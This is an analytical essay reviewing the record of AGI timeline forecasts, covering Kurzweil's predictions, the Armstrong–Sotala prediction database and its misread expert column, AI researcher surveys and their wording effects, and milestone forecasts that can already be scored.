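These tasks are much easier to check than Kurzweil's "any cognitive task". The mathematical task looked very hard in 2022, but AI systems have since become good at writing proofs that a computer can check. It now seems the closest to done, although "arbitrary proofs" sets a high standard. Cooking is probably the furthest away because it needs a robot. But Marcus's standard requires only three of the tasks, so an AI could meet it by handling films, novels and proofs.

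The outcome would depend largely on what "reliably" means. Current models can discuss novels and films at length, but a sceptical judge could still find mistakes. Since Musk never took the bet, nobody is responsible for deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. In 2024 Marcus stood by his forecast that there would be no AGI by 2029.

### Has AGI arrived early?

If Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Kurzweil's date was too late. That would be unusual for him, because his failed predictions have mostly been too early. That same month, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report, said he still expected AGI around 2029, so the best-known AGI optimist was more cautious than Brockman.

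The following month, the economist John Quiggin took the opposite view from Brockman. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, so the comparison doesn't fit him, though it fits some other forecasters. The first date was thirty years away in 1999 and is now three years away. Critics can hold him to both years, whatever they think of how he chose them.

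People also disagree about how much the Turing test results help answer the question. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and show signs of thought, people who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. More evidence from the same kind of test could persuade only the last group. Others think the test is out of date. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that proposes to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human, and says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

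The claim that AGI is here looks premature by Kurzweil's own definition. That definition requires a system to do "any cognitive task" that educated people can do, so failing at a single ordinary one is enough to fall short. GPT-5 had a clear gap in 2025 because it couldn't store new long-term memories. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with extra software, which suggests that such gaps can depend on the surrounding software as much as on the model. That makes 2029 look more plausible than it did when Kapor took the bet, but a high score in unfamiliar puzzle environments doesn't test most of what educated people do.

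Kurzweil's AGI prediction has no committee to judge it, no agreed list of tasks and no exact deadline. "By 2029" could mean before the year begins, though the bet gives him until it ends. These gaps won't matter if most experts agree by then that machines can do any cognitive task. If experts still disagree, the bet, which is decided by 24 hours of interviews, may be the only part of his forecast that anyone other than Kurzweil has the authority to judge.

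## What collections of past predictions show

One forecaster's record, such as Kurzweil's, can't show whether people in general are good at predicting AGI. The best-known attempt to find out began when the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to build a database of published predictions about AI since 1950. They collected 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

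In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart and looked no different from non-experts' dates. The experts did disagree that widely, but the finding that their dates resembled non-experts' came from a misread spreadsheet, and people still cite that finding.

### Turning statements into years

Few of the 95 predictions included a median date. To compare them, Armstrong turned each one into a single year:

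- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, he took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for something below human level, or only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He found roughly as many of one as of the other, and not many of either.

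These rules can produce dates that nobody had in mind. John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977 would become a prediction of 2229, the midpoint. Armstrong also had to decide whether a phrase like "within forty years" was a range, which would become a prediction of twenty years, or an end date, which would become a prediction of forty. AI Impacts later pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, though most people would mean much the same by them.

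### Do people expect AGI just before they die?

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular theories about AI predictions. One began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected all the public predictions of this she could find and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, wrote that the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data.

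Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned Maes's observation into a law in 2007 and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law, as stated in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly charted the predictions of the singularity he could find, and half of them put it before the forecaster's death, assuming everyone lived to 100. His chart hardly supports the law, since half is not a majority and few people live that long.

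Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people predict that AI will arrive close to the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly across their chart, which covers thirty years on either side of the expected death, about 18 per cent would fall in that window anyway.

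AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones.

AI Impacts concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. It might still hold for mind uploading, which Maes had looked at, or for the singularity, since either could save the forecaster's life more directly. Kelly also suggested a reason other than fear of death, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they set their predictions in the part of the future they can picture.

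Some individuals do fit the law, such as Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and will turn 81 in 2029. But wishful thinking can't fully explain early dates, because some people who give them also think AI may kill everyone. AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would test for wishful thinking more directly than looking at their ages.

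### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The other theory is that forecasters always predict AGI will arrive in about twenty years. That is supposedly soon enough to make their work sound important, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala counted the years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave. They found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent). They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer dates in this range. Nearly two thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range, and the midpoint rule may have moved some of the others into it.

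Testing whether AGI is always predicted to be about the same number of years away also requires predictions from different periods. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* analyzes a cleaned-up version of the same data and finds that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the expected wait was only 0.13. This seems to support the theory, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, too short a period to test it properly.

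The older evidence is mixed. All six pre-1980 predictions in the dataset gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. But in the 1972 survey of computer scientists, nearly three quarters expected to wait more than 20 years.

The average wait can stay constant even if each person names one year and never changes it. This would happen if the people who publish predictions in any decade were mostly those who think AGI is about twenty years off. To distinguish this from people postponing their predictions, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, but the database contains few repeated predictions.

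Sarma and colleagues call the pattern "moving horizon" bias and list it among the weaknesses of expert surveys, though they warn that the dataset was limited. But most of the data came from published statements rather than surveys. Their report also contains a good counterexample. The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a fairly undemanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about seven.

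Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, and the waits they predicted were much like those in the others. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions might therefore suffer from the same biases. But forecasts of the same length can have different results. A twenty-year forecast made in 1960 expired in 1980, while one made in 2010 runs until 2030.

### The misread column

Katja Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. She had been using the same data for AI Impacts. The public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts, and Grace told a reader she thought she had noticed the problem while looking for one, though she couldn't remember exactly.

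The dataset had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date. The eight possible entries included "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Grace worked out that "expert authority" meant either that an expert had given a date on intuition alone or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. This label appeared on 62 predictions and not on the other 33, which matched the paper's counts of expert and non-expert predictions. Sotala also thought that someone must have misread the label as meaning that the forecaster was an expert.

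An expert who gave an argument for his date therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who work on AGI, had predictions in the non-expert group. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky.

The label was somewhat related to expertise. People who appeared in both groups accounted for only a little over 10 per cent of the data, and Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group. But she thought the label matched expertise too loosely for the comparison to be much of a guide to experts. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that dates resting on "expert authority" looked much like dates reached in other ways. That isn't very surprising, since, as Grace noted,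 Kurzweil gives roughly the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

This study therefore does not support the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable. That doesn't prove that experts are better, and Grace did not have time to classify everyone correctly and repeat the analysis.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014, before anyone found the error, and added that the predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still repeated the claim nine years after Grace's post, citing a 2015 version of the study from the year before the correction. The paper uses the claim as evidence that timelines are uncertain, but it also has plenty of other evidence for that.

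Armstrong and Sotala also doubted experts for a theoretical reason that the error doesn't affect. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon find out whether they were right. AGI will first arrive only once, and most people who predict it get no feedback for decades. Experts might therefore know far more than everyone else about how AI works and still be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive.

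### What the groups predicted

After Grace found the error, Armstrong recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' four groups of forecasters. The first two columns of figures below are his, and the last is AI Impacts' median for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
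| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency is much clearer for AGI researchers and futurists than for other AI researchers. His percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers and 6 of 22 by other AI researchers falling in that range. If those counts are right and the two groups had the same tendency, the AGI researchers' share would be at least that far above the other researchers' share by chance about one time in nine.

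Before sorting the data, AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and predictions that the same person had made within ten years of each other. It also added some that Wang and Potter had missed, for a final set of 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, so the duplicates and survey results had not distorted it much.

AI Impacts also read the predictions another way, recording the earliest year in which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year in which it implied the opposite. Someone who said only that AI would not exist by 2080 would count towards the second figure but not the first. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively, a few years later than Armstrong's.

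AGI researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* ranks the members of each group by optimism and compares those at the same rank. The most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates about five years earlier than the most optimistic of the other AI researchers, and the gap grew to at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

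AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests a reason. People who expect fast AI progress are more likely to go into AI, and people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. Their dates would then be earlier than those of equally knowledgeable people in other careers. Because AI and AGI researchers make most of the collected predictions, AI Impacts estimated that this bias could make the collected dates too early by decades.

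But AGI researchers could also have expected AGI sooner because they knew more about it, and AI Impacts acknowledged that it couldn't rule this out. This explanation seems more plausible now than it did in 2015, because AI has since progressed faster than most people expected, and many forecasters now give dates closer to 2033 than to 2051. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, correcting for AGI researchers' optimism will have made the forecast less accurate.

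### Who gets into a database

A database of public predictions leaves out people who never made one publicly, and their views probably differed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people rarely write a book to say something their readers already believe. In its example, ten authors write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so anyone who collects predictions from the books will find no later dates.

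Some of the bias came from how the compilers recorded answers. The original database included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The database counted only the first answer as a prediction, so the 70-year figure came from the question.

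AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, since survey respondents answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The comparison was rough, but the typical median differed by around a decade at most, which is too small to explain the whole gap between AGI researchers and everyone else.

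Ninety-five predictions are also a small part of what people have published. *Forecasting AI Progress* quotes AI Impacts as knowing of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including ones from surveys. More entries wouldn't remove the biases, and compilers would still make mistakes. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* originally gave the date 2035 for a forecast by the research group Forethought. The forecast was for a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrived, whenever that was. Jessica Taylor corrected the entry after a reader noticed the mistake.

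The biggest limitation is that most of the predicted dates haven't passed. The median of Armstrong's dates is 2030, so at least half were still in the future in December 2026. The predictions whose dates have passed are again the ones with the shortest timelines.

The spread of dates in the database still limits how accurate the forecasters could have been. If two people give dates 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AGI arrives. Gaps of that size were common, so many forecasters will turn out to be badly wrong, though the spread doesn't show which ones.

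### Predicting an insight

Armstrong and Sotala thought the difficulty of predicting AGI depended on whether it needed "grind" or "insight". Grind means hard work and money, and people predict its results fairly well, as with the steady improvement of computer chips. Insight means new ideas, whose timing is much harder to predict.

Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove it. The only clue they offered was its age, which suggested that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". AGI could be even harder to predict, because nobody knew which ideas it was missing, while mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove.

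Fourteen years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

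The age of the problem had been a poor guide to when it would be solved. One rule of thumb assumes that people are looking at a problem at a random point in the time it stays unsolved. By that rule, a conjecture that had been open for 153 years in 2012 had only about an 8 per cent chance of being settled by 2026.

Experts who had seen modern AI also disagreed about such problems. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance and another quarter gave 30 per cent, about a year before AI solved one.

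This supports Armstrong and Sotala's view that insights are hard to date, but it also blurs their distinction between insight and grind. Nobody could have written 17 million lines of proof by hand, so this insight required grind that a computer had to do. If AI can turn computing power into new ideas, the growth of computing power is a better guide to when those ideas will come than Armstrong and Sotala allowed. But a forecaster in 2012 would still have had to guess how much computing power the proof would take, just as Kurzweil and Cotra had to guess how much AGI would take.

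## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a date

A survey can reach people who would never have published a prediction, and they all answer the same question, but many of them may not have thought about it before. In the main surveys since 2009, AI researchers' median dates for machines that match or outperform people have mostly fallen between 2040 and the early 2060s. The same researchers have given much later dates when the organisers worded the question differently.

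### Samples, questions and medians

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the respondents' median date for superhuman AGI as 2045. People who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, and 21 answers are too few to show much even about conference attendees.

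The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The groups' medians fell between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom invited roughly 550 people and only 170 answered, though Everitt and colleagues give the size of the survey as 550.

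AI Impacts began a series of surveys in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that need no human help to do every task better than people do, and at a lower cost. This definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, and respondents gave a later date, with an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

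Other kinds of experts gave similar answers. Toby Walsh asked 200 AI authors and 101 robotics experts almost the same question for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median answer was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that set an easier target than the 2016 survey. Machines had to do only about 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers analysed in the same way. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, so either respondents had become more pessimistic or they had not paid much attention to the definition.

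The 2019 team also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition. Collections of published predictions lack this kind of evidence. In little more than three years, the combined date for the 49 people they could match had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys went back to the 2016 definition, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two.

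| Survey | Answers | Response rate | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Not given | Reach superhuman AGI | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 to 2050, by group |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 experts | Not given | Almost the same as in 2016 | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
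| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 524, of which 296 usable | 20% | About 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

### Thirteen years earlier after one year

The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The date for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then back to 2116 in 2023.

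The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the change, because authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else in 2023. But forecasts for particular tasks moved far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the even-chance date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move. Even so, it is hard to tell what they thought had changed. Perhaps the events of 2023 made human-level AI seem closer without affecting forecasts for tasks such as folding laundry.

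AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a 2025 post about the survey's methods, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. The newest published median from the largest series is therefore three years old.

### How the answers become one date

The 2047 date comes from combining 1,714 people's answers in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50.
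2. The analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three points. This gives each respondent a probability for every year.
3. For each year, they take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities.
4. They report the year in which that mean reaches 50 per cent.

The analysts average probabilities because averaging years would give absurd results. Some people answered "never", which the analysts entered as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

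The mean of the probabilities still gives a lot of weight to people with strong views. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 1 per cent. The mean is 37 per cent, well above the middle researcher's 20. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, which may partly reflect a minority who thought it quite likely by then.

Adamczewski instead used the median probability for each year and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. He got an even chance by 2073 from the same questionnaires that had produced 2047. He had "very low" confidence that using the median was an improvement, and recommended giving a range instead of a single year. Even a range for the typical expert hides most of the disagreement, since a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1 per cent chance and another quarter more than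 60 per cent.

The choice of curve matters much less. A gamma curve often can't pass through all three points, and in one case it turned a respondent's 90 per cent into 99.98 per cent, but Adamczewski found that a more flexible curve barely changed the combined result.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The AI Impacts surveys ask about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a definite view could answer either version from the same curve of probability over time.

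The 2023 survey randomly assigned researchers to one of two versions of the question. Those asked to name a year put an even chance at 2040, 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come almost entirely from the question. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight because, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the results, nobody knows which is more accurate.

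The median answers before any curve-fitting show the same effect:

| Target | Years until an even chance | Chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

The effect also appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022. It may arise because people use the years in the question as a guide to what is reasonable. If a survey asks about the next 40 years, an even chance by the end of that period may seem like a moderate answer.

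### Asking about tasks or about occupations

In the 2023 survey, the dates for every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply, it's hard to see why surgery would take decades longer to become automatable.

The gap shouldn't include the time employers take to adopt the machines, because the survey's instructions read, "Think feasibility, not adoption," though some respondents may have ignored them. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

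Grace and colleagues suggest other explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs might have reminded them of difficulties. The most common type of job they named was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own.

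The 2016 answers conflict even more clearly. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task better than people in 30 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to take 109 years to automate. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and 124 years. AI research is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do AI research.

### Do the respondents have a date in mind?

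These results suggest that most respondents don't have a settled date and work one out when surveyed. In 2023, only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Respondents also seem to know little about one another's views. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10 per cent said "a lot", although their predicted dates differed enormously.

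But people can have a real belief that is too vague to produce a consistent date. Someone might think that human-level AI is likely this century and unlikely in the next few years, without having an opinion on whether 2040 is a better guess than 2057. The 2023 survey also found a real change. The people who gave probabilities had later dates, but even they reached an even chance in 34 years, compared with 37 years for both versions of the question combined in 2022. Comparing surveys with the same wording is therefore more informative than any one date.

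The survey also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Robin Hanson had asked researchers nearly the same question, and their answers implied 200 to 400 years. His informal sample was much smaller, but the difference suggests that researchers' sense of the remaining distance had changed a great deal.

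### A panel with a strict definition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

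The main definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. (A footnote in the same post instead mentions beating "top human performance", which is harder.)

The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked how likely that was, and then for the year if it happened. The median expert gave it an 80 per cent chance, so the chance of it happening by 2050 is about half that, or 40 per cent. If the probability rises steadily between the panel's 50 per cent date of 2050 and its 75 per cent date of 2065, the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in around 2057. The 40 per cent and 2057 figures are approximate,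 because the medians of two separate answers needn't fit together exactly.

### How much of the gap with company leaders is definition?

In the same month, Demis Hassabis said that AGI was three to five years away, or between 2029 and 2031. That is about twenty years before the panel's date.

Forecast dates can depend heavily on how AGI is defined. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Their median forecasts gave an even chance of automating 90 per cent of human tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50. The 2026 panel also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. Someone who considered that AGI could accept all of the panel's forecasts and still give 2030 as the date.

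Hassabis requires AGI to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and Dario Amodei has predicted that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks by 2027 or 2028. Both standards are roughly as demanding as the panel's.

Other forecasters have also combined a strict definition with an early date. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals worried about the consequences. They chose to take part, so they are no more representative than company leaders, but their forecasts show that a strict definition doesn't by itself lead to a date of 2050.

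The panel's definition also requires that the system be on sale at a limited price and that most of the panel agree that it counts. Since people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, that agreement could come late. If these requirements add three to five years, which is only a guess, they explain about a fifth of the gap with Hassabis. The rest is mostly disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The difference in definitions might explain nearly all of the gap with Jensen Huang, whose 2024 forecast only required a computer to pass human tests.

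The panel's date may also soon be outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on that measure before the survey closed.

### Who answers, and what they are experts in

About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't answer. The organisers paid respondents $50 and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be much more likely to take part. Grace found that people with first degrees from Asia, who expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, responded at 84 per cent of the average rate. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

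A more important limitation is that the surveys contact people who publish at academic venues. In 2016, 82 per cent of respondents worked in academia, and in 2019 university researchers were more likely to respond than researchers elsewhere. Staff at leading AI companies, who can see unreleased models, therefore make up a small part of the sample. Surveys of LessWrong readers have a different problem, because many of them have spent years discussing one another's predictions.

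Knowing how AI works is also different from knowing how to forecast it. Grace and colleagues say their respondents were "not forecasting experts". They hope averaging thousands of guesses will cancel many individual mistakes, as it does in some other settings. But averaging can't remove a mistake that most respondents share, such as one caused by the question's wording.

The 2016 respondents did fairly well on short-range milestones, but that is weak evidence that they can predict something decades away. The panel's superforecasters gave a median AGI date only three years before the experts', so forecasting skill made little difference. Panel members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. The extra time might help, but nobody knows whether their AGI dates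 are more accurate.

### Too early to score

None of these median dates for AGI or HLMI can be scored yet, because they are all still in the future. The 2016 survey's forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within nine years. HLMI had not arrived by 2025, but the forecast had put the chance of that at 90 per cent, so the outcome is hardly evidence for or against the forecast.

An early arrival wouldn't completely discredit the surveys either. If HLMI came in 2031, the 2023 survey's median would be sixteen years too late, but its combined curve gave HLMI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by then.

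## Forecasts that can already be scored

Some people who give dates for AGI also forecast smaller steps, such as when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of those forecasts can now be scored. They are the nearest thing to a test of AGI dates, because they concern the same technology and resolve within a few years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so even a few dozen results are useful.

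Short forecasts leave a lot untested. Someone could predict every benchmark score exactly and still be wrong about AGI by decades, because she misjudged how much of human ability the benchmarks measure. Short forecasts also can't test how well anyone predicts obstacles nobody has met yet.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. In June 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events. He counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. AI had begun writing passable high-school history essays in 2023, the year the researchers expected. The only result outside their 90 per cent range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

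His table actually shows eight forecasts that were too early. Five tasks had not been done by their predicted dates, and three more were done six months or a year late. On either count, the forecasts that were too early and too late look fairly balanced, but half of the 32 tasks were still undecided. Those with distant dates could only have been counted by then if they were done early.

The researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading systems as "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", so that date was forty years too late. The median date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, was 2051. AI has presumably done that too, since contest problems are much easier than open ones.

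A strict count would now be eight forecasts too early and eight too late. That still looks balanced, but it counts a miss of forty years the same as a miss of six months. Another twelve forecast dates fell between 2023 and 2026, including those for assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres. Each of those tasks that AI still can't do adds one forecast to the "too early" count. The researchers seem to have been roughly right about a mixed list of tasks but extremely wrong about mathematics.

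AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were much less accurate. By June 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. Some had been achieved before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus had beaten champion players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

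Alexander suspected that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard task, whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved about three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept the same wait. If a researcher answers "six years" in both surveys and the task is finished seven years after the first, the first forecast is wrong by one year and the second by five. If Alexander is right, the good score in 2016 was partly luck.

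The grading is also open to dispute, and Alexander himself called it subjective. Three judges accepted that Pluribus could "win the World Series of Poker", though it never entered the tournament. Another milestone, giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, depends entirely on what the judge thinks is good. A task can also remain undone because hardly anyone is working on it, which seems a likelier explanation for Angry Birds than that the game is especially hard for AI. These disputes could move several results by a few years, but not by enough to make 2066 an accurate forecast for proving publishable theorems.

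### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They spent four months making forecasts and then revising them in teams, with prizes for well-argued reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Thirty-eight of the 172 questions had answers by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

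| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
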